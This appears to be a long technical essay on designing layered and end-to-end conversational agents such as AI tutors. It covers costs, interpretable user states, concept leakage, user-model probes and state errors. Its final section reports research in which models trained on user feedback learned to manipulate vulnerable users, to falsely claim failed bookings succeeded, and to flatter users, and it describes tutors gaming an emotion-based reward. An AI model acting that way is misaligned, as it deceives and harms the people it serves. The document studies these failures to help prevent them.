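A school with 350 pupils would reach this number once each pupil had used the tutor about 40 times. The GPU price behind the $400 is from 2025 and the token price is only a round number, so a developer should use current quotes for both.

The result depends heavily on the data. If the developer must spend $300 to produce and label conversations, the small policy saves only $100 in training, and the break-even point falls to about 3,400 conversations. If tokens cost three times as much, the data alone cost about $900, and end-to-end training is cheaper from the start. With existing records, a small extractor and turn-by-turn updates, the extra cost falls to $0.0088 per conversation, and the break-even point rises to about 45,000 conversations.

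These calculations hold only if one policy covers everything the tutor teaches. Nam and colleagues trained theirs on a single problem, and on seven others it did no better than prompting. If each problem needed its own $300 dataset, a hundred problems would cost $30,000. The $400 end-to-end run covered about 2,000 problems, and the researchers tested the resulting tutor on new ones.

Hosting can favour the layered design much more strongly. A team that trains its own language model may have to keep a GPU running even when no one is using the tutor. At $2 an hour, one GPU costs $1,440 a month, more than three times the cost of the training run. A layered tutor that uses a language model through a web service pays only for use, and the 44,000 input tokens in a conversation cost about $0.044. Leaving aside the cost of output, the layered tutor is cheaper to run up to about 33,000 conversations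 a month. This advantage disappears if a provider hosts the trained model and charges by the token.

### What it costs to change the system

Developers usually train an agent more than once. Changing the discount factor or the penalty for failure in the layered tutor requires only retraining the small policy on the same records, whereas each new penalty setting for the end-to-end tutor required another training run, at about $400. Other changes to the layered tutor cost more than retraining the policy. Adding a feature means running the extractor over all the records again, and a new list of actions means relabelling every tutor turn.

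A policy that returns the label "ask a question" can pass it to any language model, whereas an end-to-end tutor needs a new training run when the model changes. Policies with learned actions are harder to move. The planner in Dialogue Action Tokens and the 128 latent codes are both tied to one model's internal vectors, and moving the codes to a new model would require repeating the expensive preparation on images and text.

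Named actions transfer more easily to a new generator, but their values still depend on the generator, as the example of specific praise showed. The planning methods that Ma and colleagues compared also had different effects on GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-14B. Consulting an imagined expert gave GPT-5.5 its best score in emotional support but lowered Qwen3-14B's return on that task from 0.539 to 0.407. DialogXpert, in which a small trained network chooses among actions that a language model proposes, lowered GPT-5.5's bargaining return from 0.484 to 0.473 and raised Qwen3-14B's from 0.353 to 0.389. The differences for DialogXpert are small for 100 conversations, and Ma and colleagues don't report whether they retrained the network for each generator. The drop with the imagined expert is much larger, but Qwen3-14B may have given worse advice as well as used it differently.

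A team that changes its generator should therefore budget for new data. A confusion table with 100 replies for each of four actions needs only 400 replies, but estimating the actions' new values takes whole conversations. Suppose the team runs 2,500, as many as Nam and colleagues added to their first data set. The tutor records its states and actions as it runs, so they need no separate labelling. At ten turns per conversation, the layered tutor would process 110 million tokens and a simulated pupil about 38 million, which would cost roughly $150 at $1 per million. That is less than the $400 for a new end-to-end run, but the team may have to pay the $150 again whenever a provider withdraws or updates the model. With either design, a team that keeps its own copy of an open model can choose when to replace it.

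## What a readable state and action let an observer check

The extra step that makes a layered turn more expensive also leaves a record. A tutor like the one Nam and colleagues built could log a turn as:

> Frustrated: yes. Off topic: yes. Turn: 9. Action: refocus.

A teacher can read the estimated state and the chosen action without knowing machine learning. If the teacher thinks the pupil was joking rather than frustrated, they can change that value, run the policy again and see whether the action changes. If they agree with the estimated state but would have encouraged the pupil, they can dispute the choice of action. With an end-to-end tutor, the teacher normally has only its replies, perhaps some reasoning text, and thousands of unnamed numbers inside the network to examine.

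Nam and colleagues count this as an advantage over training at the level of tokens, because a readable action makes the tutor's intent clear to its designer. The log line supports that conclusion only if three claims are true:

- **The variables mean what their names say.** The extractor marks "frustrated" because the pupil is frustrated and not for some other reason.
- **The policy uses the variables as it appears to.** It chose "refocus" because of the values in the log.
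- **The reply follows from the action.** What the pupil reads depends mainly on the choice to refocus.

Evidence that a readable user profile affects a model is not evidence that the model captures the user's tastes. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) examines a recommender that describes each user in a short text profile. Editing a profile shifted the model's internal representation of the user in a consistent direction. But when the researchers grouped 1,500 users by these representations, the groups reflected the wording of the profiles and matched the users' favourite genres no better than chance (the adjusted Rand index was 0.0008, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

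### Whether the variables mean what their names say

An observer can first compare the extractor's answers with human labels, as described earlier. Nam and colleagues report no such check for their 25 features or their action labels. Some problems are visible in the list of questions itself. One question asks whether the student has asked diagnostic questions to assess the student's own mathematical level, but the researchers presumably meant to ask whether the tutor had. Four others overlap heavily: whether the pupil is producing mathematical content, is going off topic, has written something unrelated to the problem, and is talking about the problem. Claude could answer these inconsistently, and a log that shows only one of them would hide the conflict. A reader can find such faults in a list of questions, but not in a vector of unnamed numbers.

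Agreement with human labels doesn't rule out a less obvious fault, which researchers have studied in *concept bottleneck models*. These are usually image classifiers that first predict named concepts, such as "has a red breast", and then use them to predict a label, such as the bird's species. A layered agent has a similar structure, with the user state in place of the concepts and the action in place of the label.

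*Leakage* occurs when the predicted value of a concept carries information beyond the concept itself. Suppose engineers train both parts of a bird classifier together and let each concept take any value from 0 to 1. The network might output 0.91 for a robin's red breast and 0.97 for a bullfinch's. Both values count as "yes", so the predictions look accurate, but the second part can use the difference between the values to identify the species.

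*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage about other concepts from leakage about the task. Task leakage occurs when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is the concept's true value, Ĉ is its predicted value, and Y is the label. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Suppose half of a tutor's pupils solve a problem, and frustration has no effect on who does. The extractor marks 70% of the pupils who will fail as frustrated, but only 30% of those who will succeed, because it reacts to muddled arithmetic as well as to tone. The extracted value then carries about 0.12 bits of information about success, although the true value carries none. A policy can use this information to teach better. But when the log shows "frustrated" and "instruct", the real reason for the action may be the muddled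 arithmetic. If a teacher corrects the value to "no" for a calm but muddled pupil, the policy loses the information that made "instruct" a good choice. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues more generally that leakage makes concepts harder to interpret and to intervene on.

Nam and colleagues' tutor has some protection against leakage, because its extractor isn't trained together with the policy and most of the extractor's answers are yes or no. Restricting concepts to yes or no is also known to reduce leakage in image models. It doesn't prevent all leakage, since the leak in the frustration example passes through a yes-or-no value. States made of probabilities or learned numbers can leak more. In tests reported in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a model with continuous concept values leaked strongly.

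*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test that a team could adapt. The test ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, from weakest to strongest. It then trains one simple classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on their predicted values. If the classifier trained on predicted values does better, those values leak information about the label. For a tutor, people would label a sample of turns, and the classifiers would predict whether the pupil goes on to solve the problem. Several people should label each turn, because random errors in the human labels would make the extractor's values look better by comparison, which could be mistaken for leakage.

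Another test, from *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones. If the second part of the model relies on what the concepts mean, its accuracy should stay the same or rise, so a drop suggests that it was using something else. A simulator with an explicit user state, such as Cog-Sim, would make this test practical for a conversational agent because the true values are known.

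*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that the stability of its leakage measure depended on the classifier used to compute it, and validated the measure mainly on synthetic data. A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four kinds of model, and the extra information that a concept carried about the label ranged from 0.002 to 0.108. The model with the lowest score had little leakage because it predicted the label directly from the image, without using its concepts.

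### Whether the policy uses them as it appears to

The log line lists some inputs and an action, and a reader naturally assumes that the inputs explain the action. To test this, an observer can change one variable, keep the others fixed and run the policy again. If the policy has only a few inputs, the observer can tabulate every case. Here is part of such a table for an invented policy with three inputs:

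| Off topic | Frustrated | Action on turn 9 | Action on turn 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Refocus | Instruct |
| Yes | No | Refocus | Instruct |
| No | Yes | Encourage | Instruct |
| No | No | Ask | Instruct |

On turn 9, this policy refocuses any pupil who is off topic, so the frustration recorded in the log had no effect on the choice. On turn 17, it takes the same action whatever the pupil's state. A teacher might approve of the first line of the table but object to the last column, which can't be seen from any single log entry. The log could also include the Q-values. If "refocus" has a value of 0.31 and "encourage" 0.30, the two actions were nearly tied.

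With three inputs and twenty turns, the full table has only 80 rows. Nam and colleagues' policy has 25 inputs, so a log line with three values leaves out 22 others that may have determined the action. Even a table limited to the recorded cases would have about 20,000 rows, if their conversations averaged ten turns. Software can summarise these cases by changing one feature in every recorded state and counting how often the action changes. But overlapping features have to change together, because the data may contain no pupil who is both "off topic" and "talking about the problem", and the policy's response to that combination would be a guess.

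The test also needs an expected result. The planner in Dialogue Action Tokens receives 4,096 numbers from a language model, and an engineer who changes one of them has no reason to expect one action rather than another. A short list of named states isn't enough either if a language model chooses the action. PUMA, the counselling system, has only three stages, but a prompted model picks the action using written rules as well as the stage, so a table of stages and actions would be incomplete.

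An engineer can train a decision tree to imitate a policy too large to tabulate, then read the tree. Nigro, Gunes and colleagues (2026) did this in *HiBRIDGE* for a robot that talks with small groups. A network takes 158 numbers describing the conversation and picks both the kind of remark and whether to address one person or the whole group. A language model then writes the words. One version of the network makes a single choice among ten combinations. Others decide in steps, for example first choosing whether to start a new thread or respond to an existing one, but this had no significant effect on how well the network predicted the recorded robots' behaviour.

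The researchers fitted a tree to each decision, and GPT-5.4 turned the path through the trees into a written explanation. Twenty people compared explanations for the same video clips. They preferred those from the stepwise network in 45 of 80 judgements and those from the single-choice network in 23. In another task, they watched clips that stopped just before the robot spoke and guessed what kind of remark it would make and to whom. Seeing either kind of explanation, with the answer masked, didn't make their guesses significantly more accurate.

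Nigro and colleagues suggest that the task was hard because several remarks were often plausible, and a study of 20 people could miss a moderate effect. Even so, people can prefer an explanation that doesn't help them predict the system better. A tree also only approximates the network, so its users need to know how often the two pick the same action. Even when they agree, the tree and the network may have used different features.

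### How much of the reply the action explains

An earlier section described how to measure execution error, where the reply doesn't carry out the chosen action. Even when a reply carries out the action correctly, it can depend mostly on the conversation, which the generator also receives. This limits how much of the reply an observer can explain from the log.

To measure the limit, a team can hold the action fixed and vary the conversation. Suppose it takes 50 conversations, requests each of the four actions in every one, and generates several replies each time. It then scores each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the remaining solution it gives away. The variance of these scores might look like this:

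| What varies | Variance of the score |
|---|---|
| Random sampling only | 0.01 |
| Sampling and conversation, with the action fixed | 0.05 |
| Sampling, conversation and action | 0.08 |

Here the action accounts for 0.03 of the 0.08 (38%), the conversation for 0.04 (50%), and chance for the remaining 0.01. A log of actions would therefore be a poor guide to how much help pupils receive. The same action might explain far more of another property, such as whether the reply ends with a question, so the team has to choose a score that matters for learning.

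Some variation between conversations is harmless, because a question about lemons should differ from one about speed. A stricter test uses pairs of conversations that differ only in something irrelevant, such as spelling. If pupils who make spelling mistakes get easier questions, the generator is adapting to an estimate of the pupil that is not in the user state, and the log entries for the two conversations would be identical.

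### Reasoning text in an end-to-end model

An end-to-end model has no logged state or action, but it may write out its reasoning. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained versions of their tutor that plan each reply in text hidden from the pupil, which they present as a way for people to observe the tutor. In their examples, the tutor uses this text to solve the problem for itself or to plan how to explain a mistake. With the penalty at λ = 1.5, a tutor that wrote out its reasoning raised pupils' success rate by 17.0 points, compared with 21.2 without it, and leaked the solution in 7.4% of conversations, compared with 5.4%, but a separate scoring model rated its teaching slightly higher.

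This text can be more informative than 25 numbers because it can describe the exact mistake. But the plan may not determine the reply, since the reward depends on how the conversation turns out, not on whether the reasoning lists the real grounds for the reply. An engineer can test the connection by editing the plan, for example by changing "the pupil averaged the two speeds" to "the pupil forgot the return journey", and letting the model continue. If the reply still addresses averaging, the model didn't rely on that part of the plan.

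Reasoning text can also omit things that influence a model's behaviour. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Zhong and colleagues (2026) that leading models change their behaviour according to who they infer the user is, but rarely mention this in what they write.

### TalkTuner and its dashboard

Another approach is to look for an estimate of the user in the network's internal activity, usually with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from that activity. In an early and influential experiment, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built probes for LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model that is now long out of date. Language models wrote 13,900 conversations in which they played users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic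 status. The researchers then added "I think the age of this user is" to the end of each conversation, with "age" replaced as needed by another attribute, and trained the probes on the model's activity at the last word. These *reading probes* identified the attribute in 94% to 98% of new synthetic conversations.

The researchers trained a second set of probes, called *control probes*, on the activity at the end of the user's message. Adding a control probe's weights to the activity in ten layers pushed the model towards a chosen attribute. For each attribute, they asked the model 30 questions under two opposite settings, and GPT-4 correctly matched the replies to the settings in 93% to 100% of cases. When they set socioeconomic status to low, the model said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had offered some before.

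The TalkTuner system shows these estimates beside the chat, with a confidence level for each. Users can fix an attribute at a chosen value and regenerate the answer. Nineteen people used three versions of the interface: one without the dashboard, one with only its display, and one with both its display and controls. They asked for help with an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan.

After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. A program that always guessed "adult, college-educated, female" would have done better, scoring at least 82%, because all 19 participants had a degree, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. Over all turns, the estimates were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

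Using the controls, nearly half of the participants found biased responses that they could not otherwise have noticed. One asked for a ten-day itinerary and got only eight days with socioeconomic status set to low. Three got more detailed answers after setting gender to male. Participants wanted to keep the display and the controls, but seven raised privacy concerns and five found it uncomfortable to see the model's inferences about them. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of its estimates, and participants' trust often fell when they discovered stereotyped answers.

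One man kept getting suggestions for dresses while the dashboard showed him as female. The probe had accurately read the chatbot's mistaken estimate of his gender, which was behind its answers. A display like this can therefore help find bias even when it misdescribes the user, as long as it accurately shows the model's estimate.

### Whether the probes found a user model

High accuracy on synthetic conversations doesn't show that a probe describes the model well. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on the same conversations without a language model, using only the frequencies of words, word pairs and short character strings.

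| Attribute | Word and character frequencies | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 96% | 97% | 95% |

The wording alone predicts the attributes about as well as the probes do. Part of the signal was the style of the model that wrote the conversations, since accuracy fell to between 76% and 90% when Garg trained the classifier on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those by Llama. Garg concludes only that these scores can't establish that the model has an internal estimate of its user, not that it lacks one. The editing experiments are separate evidence that the directions found by the probes can change replies, but they don't show that the model uses those directions in the same way when nobody intervenes.

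Garg proposes judging any probe against a *floor*, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a *ceiling*, which is what the full input could predict:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For gender, the floor is 92% and the ceiling is 100%, so a difference of two points is about a quarter of the gap, and the ratio is too unstable to interpret. A test of whether a tutor model represents a misconception therefore needs data with a low floor. For example, pupils could reply with only a number, such as 45 when the speeds are 30 and 60. A system would have to work through the arithmetic to detect the habit of averaging speeds, and word frequencies would be little help if the speeds changed from problem to problem.

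### Reading and editing the estimate in newer models

Holmov and colleagues take user attributes from a model's own answers instead of assigning them in advance. They give the model about 58,000 texts, some 27,000 of them real conversations and the rest adversarial prompts from a safety dataset. They then ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 attributes such as education, emotional state and the complexity of the user's reasoning. The model's probabilities for the options serve as its "beliefs". A small matrix compresses the model's activity during the conversation into a *user vector* of 128 numbers. A second matrix writes this vector into a copy of the model that receives only the question, so all the copy's information about the user has to come through those 128 numbers. Training adjusts the two matrices until the copy gives the same probabilities as the original.

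Probes on this vector recovered the model's answers almost as well as probes on the full activity, which is 32 times larger. To edit an answer, the researchers added the difference between the average vectors for two values, such as "male" and "female". In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed 78% of the answers to the intended value, compared with 21% when the same method was applied to the full activity and 13% with random vectors. Editing the smaller vector also worked better than the alternatives in two other models of similar size, but by smaller margins.

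Editing one attribute also affected others. In the Llama model, answers about the other 12 attributes changed 37% of the time on average. An engineer who edits one attribute in a user vector may therefore change several others unintentionally, which does not happen when a teacher corrects "frustrated" in a layered tutor's log.

The experiment also casts doubt on probes trained with artificial cues. Holmov and colleagues trained some probes on prompts that stated or hinted at the user's attributes. These probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 out of a maximum of 1 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on new texts from the main collection. Probes on the user vector scored 0.66 to 0.68 on those texts.

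All these scores measure agreement with the model's own answers, not with facts about the users. The method covers only the attributes researchers ask about. But the estimates affect more than multiple-choice answers, since changing a user's inferred intent changed how often the Llama model refused the same request.

A layered tutor's generator is also a language model, so it may contain a similar estimate of the pupil in addition to the logged user state. If the generator is an open model, a team can check this by keeping the conversation, state and action fixed, changing the generator's internal activations to represent a lower level of education, and comparing the replies. If the questions become easier, an estimate of the pupil that isn't in the log can affect the generator's replies. A team that uses a model through a web service can't access its activations and can only vary the text,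 as in the spelling test.

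## When the state misrepresents the person

The entry "frustrated: yes" in a tutor's log records the extractor's estimate. The pupil may not be frustrated, but the policy acts on the estimate anyway. The state may lack a variable that matters, hold a wrong or outdated value, be less accurate for some groups of people, or rest on evidence that the policy's own actions have distorted. These failures show up in different ways and need different fixes.

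### A needed variable is missing

Suppose a tutor's state records that a pupil has made no progress for two turns, but not why. Half of these pupils are confused and half are bored. The invented figures below give each group's chance of solving the problem after each action.

| Action | Confused pupils | Bored pupils | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Refocus | 20% | 90% | 55% |

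Confused and bored pupils share one state, a problem called aliasing, so a policy that receives only that state has to treat them alike. Its best choice is to instruct everyone, which succeeds 60% of the time. If the state distinguished the two groups, the policy could instruct the confused pupils and refocus the bored ones, and the success rate would rise to 85%. More training data can't close this 25-point gap, because the policy's input would still be the same for both groups.

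A real extractor would sometimes mistake one condition for the other. If it does so 20% of the time, confused pupils succeed 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68% of the time and bored pupils 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80%. The average is 74%. With an error rate of e, the average is 85 − 55e, so the distinction stops helping at e = 25/55, or about 45%. Even an unreliable variable can be much better than none when the groups need such different actions.

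The tutor could also ask, "Is something unclear, or have you had enough of this problem?" If the answer reliably showed which was true, asking would be worthwhile as long as the lost time or patience, for example, lowered success by less than 25 points. A tutor that already had the extractor with 20% errors would gain only 11 points from asking.

Aliasing also makes the policy depend on the mix of pupils in its training data. If bored pupils made up 60% of a new class, instructing everyone would succeed 56% of the time and refocusing everyone 62%. The policy's learned choice, to instruct, would then be wrong, although neither kind of pupil had changed.

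Different outcomes from the same state and action are a sign of a missing variable if something in the transcript predicts which outcome occurs. Variation alone isn't enough, because outcomes also vary by chance. Nam and colleagues suspected lost information when their cloned tutor did worse than the prompted tutor it imitated.

A variable can also be missing because one label covers two conditions. Ma and colleagues warn against treating acceptance of an argument as commitment to act. A donor may agree that a charity is well run without having decided to give, and a persuader that merges the two may ask for money too early. Adak and colleagues describe a similar problem in tutoring, where too coarse a list of skills produces mastery estimates that are consistent but educationally wrong. A pupil who can average speeds over equal times but not over equal distances might get a middling score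 for "average speed", which describes neither ability. The remedy is to split the variable and check that the extractor can tell the new values apart often enough to be useful.

### A variable is misread

Luo and colleagues give the example of a patient who mentions that they have been taking a new medication for two weeks. The patient may be worried about side effects, pleased with their progress or thinking of stopping, and each calls for a different reply. A state may have a variable for the patient's attitude to the medication and still hold the wrong value.

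Such errors are probably most common early in a conversation, when there is little evidence. PUMA, the counselling system that Luo and colleagues built, predicted a client's next stage correctly 61% of the time in the opening turns and 76% after the tenth. Clients may also change stage less often later, which would make prediction easier. Either way, the lower accuracy early on is a good reason to keep a policy from taking drastic actions in the first few turns.

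Some misreadings also do more harm than others. In the example above, instructing a bored student lowers the chance of success by 50 percentage points compared with the right action, and refocusing a confused one lowers it by 60. To take this difference into account, a policy needs the probability p that the student is confused, not just the label "bored". Instructing succeeds (40 + 40p)% of the time and refocusing (90 − 70p)%, so the tutor should instruct whenever p is above about 45%, even if boredom is slightly more likely.

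A designer can look for values that flip from turn to turn when no event explains the change, or that change when the extractor's question is reworded. Combining evidence over several turns reduces both problems.

### The state is out of date

A value that was correct when the system stored it can be wrong by the time the policy uses it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models notice this. In one example, a user says they cycle to work and months later mentions a broken leg, without saying they have stopped cycling. The researchers built 400 such cases with language models, had experts review them, and placed the two remarks from each in histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

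Each case came with three queries, for 1,200 in total. One was a direct question about whether the old fact still held. Another was worded as if it did, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the daily ride. The third was an ordinary request whose answer depended on the change, such as a request for the week's commuting plan.

| System | Direct question | Request that assumes the old fact | Ordinary request | Overall |
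|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised an outdated fact when asked about it, but mostly went along with a user who assumed it was still true. On ordinary requests, one memory system retrieved the newer remark in 68% of cases, but 79% of its answers in those cases were still wrong, so finding the new information wasn't the main obstacle.

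CUPMEM, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, checks stored facts when new information arrives instead of waiting for a question. It looks for facts that the new information could affect, even indirectly, and marks each one as still valid, stale, replaced or unknown. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but on ordinary requests the model still did much worse than Gemini. Improving the record therefore didn't ensure that the model acted on it.

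Some of the test cases depend on doubtful inferences. In one, a user who lived in Portland finds a desert scorpion in a boot, which is supposed to show that they have moved, but they might be on holiday. An assistant would do better to mark the address as unknown and ask the user than to replace it.

What a person wants can also change during a conversation. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, took problems with known answers and placed each at the end of a scripted conversation in which the user added details, revised earlier ones and switched to a related task, twice each. GPT 5.5 solved 99.0% of 200 grade-school mathematics problems when it received them in one message, but 80.5% after these six changes. Its score fell from 80% to 71% on database queries and from 65% to 57% on web research.

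To find out why, the researchers had GPT 5.1 state the user's current intent after every turn. It was right at least 96% of the time when the user had added or revised details, but only 89% of the time after one switch of task and 82% after two. They also restated the true intent to GPT 5.5 at every turn. On database queries with task switches, this raised its score from 65% to 75%. It scored 80% when each of the same queries was given in a single message.

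Correct tracking therefore recovered about two thirds of the loss, and the rest remained even when the model was given the right intent. A layered agent will probably have the same difficulty, because its generator still reads the earlier parts of the conversation. The scripted users changed one thing at a time and introduced each change with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", so real changes of mind may be harder to follow.

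The state may be stale if the pupil contradicts it, or if a value stays the same for many turns while the conversation moves on. One remedy is to reduce the certainty of an estimate each turn unless new evidence arrives. For example, if a pupil has a 20% chance of switching between boredom and confusion on each turn, a 90% probability of boredom should fall to 74% after one turn without new evidence and 59% after three. Certainty about moods should fall quickly, whereas a misconception can stay in the state until the next check question.

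### Errors that fall more heavily on some groups

Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, measured how well software recognises emotion in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. They collected emotion labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of which had many features of the dialect. For those tweets, only African American annotators who speak the dialect decided which emotions were present.

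SpanEmo, a widely used classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the tweets in General American English and 60% of those rich in dialect features. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake less often overall, but 2.8 times as often on the dialect tweets as on the General American ones, and it also missed joy four times as often on the dialect tweets. The exact rates depend on the threshold and the type of text. Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present at a SpanEmo score of only 0.05, which makes false alarms more likely, and public tweets differ from messages to a tutor. But a state extractor with the same weakness would mark one group of pupils as frustrated or hostile far more often than another, and the policy would respond to those wrong labels.

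An average success rate can hide harm to a smaller group. In the earlier example of confused and bored pupils, suppose the extractor is wrong 10% of the time for four fifths of them and 50% of the time for the rest. The larger group then succeeds 79.5% of the time and the smaller group 57.5%. The average is 75.1%, far above the 60% that a policy without the variable would achieve by instructing everyone, so the variable appears to help even though the smaller group does worse with it.

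Models in the study mostly agreed more with annotators who didn't speak the dialect than with those who did. A team that checks its extractor against outsiders' labels may therefore get a high score because the extractor and the labellers make the same mistakes. Teams can address this by having people from each group label their own group's messages and by reporting errors separately for each group.

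Evidence on estimates of knowledge is less direct. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that language models answer fewer questions correctly when the questions use the grammar of non-standard English dialects. A model that misreads a question could also misread a pupil's explanation and record a gap in knowledge that isn't there. Few studies appear to have measured such errors for pupils with a disability or a different first language. Even accurate estimates wouldn't be enough. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) cites evidence that language models select stereotyped learning content by race, gender, disability, income and national origin.

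### Data that confirm the policy's own picture

A tutor's next observation depends on its last action. If it classes a pupil as weak and offers only easy problems, the pupil never gets the chance to solve a hard one. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) describes the same loop in social robots, where personalised behaviour influences the user and the resulting data reinforce the system's original assumptions. Asking questions can also distort the record, because more frequent questions can produce more reports without any change in the person (*Human-Oriented World Model*, 2026). For example, a counselling agent that asks about anxiety at every turn will collect more mentions of it.

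The system can recover from a wrong estimate if it treats a failed action as evidence against that estimate. Suppose the tutor puts the probability of boredom at 60% and of confusion at 40%, and tries to refocus a pupil who is in fact confused, but the attempt fails. Refocusing fails with 10% of bored pupils and 80% of confused ones, so Bayes' rule lowers the probability of boredom to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.32), or about 16%, and the tutor tries something else. But an extractor that counts another unproductive message as further evidence of boredom would raise the estimate, and the tutor would try to refocus the pupil again.

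Retraining can make the mistake permanent. If the policy always refocuses pupils it classes as bored, its records will contain no case in which such a pupil received an explanation. Randomly choosing a different action for a small share of these pupils can reveal the error. Explaining to 5% of 1,000 such pupils, for example, gives 50 cases. About 40% of the explanations should succeed if the pupils really are bored, and about 60% if half of them are confused. The standard error is seven percentage points, so that difference would usually be visible. The experiment is acceptable only where every action that might be chosen is safe, which is easier to ensure in mathematics than in counselling.

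In a mathematical model of recommender systems, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, show that users can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in their opinions by cutting back on recommended content. But they first have to notice the influence. In the experiment reported in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), personalisation moved participants' rankings closer to the AI's, with no detectable change in how they rated the AI, so satisfaction surveys are a poor way to detect this influence.

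### When the reward depends on the estimate

The failures described so far can happen even with a good reward. A tutor rewarded for students' results on a fair test of learning does worse when its estimate of the student's state is wrong, and it gains nothing from the error. If the reward is the estimate itself, the tutor can gain from errors in it.

Suppose a tutor earns a point for every turn on which the extractor's answer to "Is the pupil frustrated?" is "no". The tutor can earn the point by clearing up the difficulty. It can also ask only yes-or-no questions, which lower the estimate of frustration by giving the pupil little room to express it. Or it can give away the answers. The pupil may then be truly content, but may also come to want only answers, which makes them easier to satisfy.

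Some systems already train on emotion. In *RLVER* (2025), a simulated user keeps an emotion score from 0 to 100, and the final score is the agent's reward. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) scores the simulated user's emotion after each reply as +1, 0 or −1 and compares alternative replies. In a simulator the score is the user's state by definition, but with a real person it would be an estimate that the agent could learn to exploit. *Echo-N1* (2025), which trained an agent for empathetic conversation, reports severe exploitation of a reward model that gave graded scores, and found a yes-or-no judgement against a reference answer more robust.

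Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some users rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful habits, and it learned to do so within a few rounds of training. In a booking task where users disliked hearing about errors, it learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

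The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable in this way. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and treated the others properly. It had no explicit user state and used background text about each person to tell the two groups apart.

The remedies they tried were unreliable. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm. Filtering out bad conversations with a judge model helped more, but in the booking task it replaced lies about the booking with subtler attempts to talk users out of it. Scores on public tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity often did not change. Because the users were simulated and the model is now old, the experiment shows that training can produce targeted manipulation but does not measure how often this happens.

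A milder version reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and that the combined changes probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The model did well in automated tests and trial users liked it, but some expert testers felt that something was off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update four days after the rollout started.

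Later work suggests that user feedback is only one source of the problem. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement and counted how often models agreed when they should have objected. Human preference data favoured agreement only weakly, and often where agreement was appropriate. Training a small model with a judge whose instructions stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness led to a rate of inappropriate agreement 2.95 points higher than training with instructions that played those values down. The largest effect came from placing a profile of the user directly before the message, which required no training and raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models.

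The profiles were synthetic, and a list of 25 numbers might not have the same effect. Still, the result is a reason to keep the user state out of the generator's prompt, as Nam and colleagues' tutor already does.

Over longer periods, a system can also change what people want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarises 2022 research on how recommender systems gain an incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, and 2024 work that extends this research to reinforcement learning in general. Stated preferences can also change without that incentive. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers successfully trained people to express preferences in the form that a learning algorithm assumes.

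One proposed limit, from *Constructive Alignment* (2026), compares a policy with a baseline:

influence at time t = distance(preferences expected under the policy, preferences expected under the baseline)

The designer caps this distance. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes an earlier method, which predicts shifts in users' preferences before deployment and penalises the unwanted ones during training. Systems trained with this penalty stayed closer to the shifts that the researchers had defined as safe. Tutors and counsellors can't just minimise influence, because their purpose is to change people. A tutor's cap, for example, would have to limit changes in a pupil's wish to be handed the answer, but not in the pupil's grasp of average speed.

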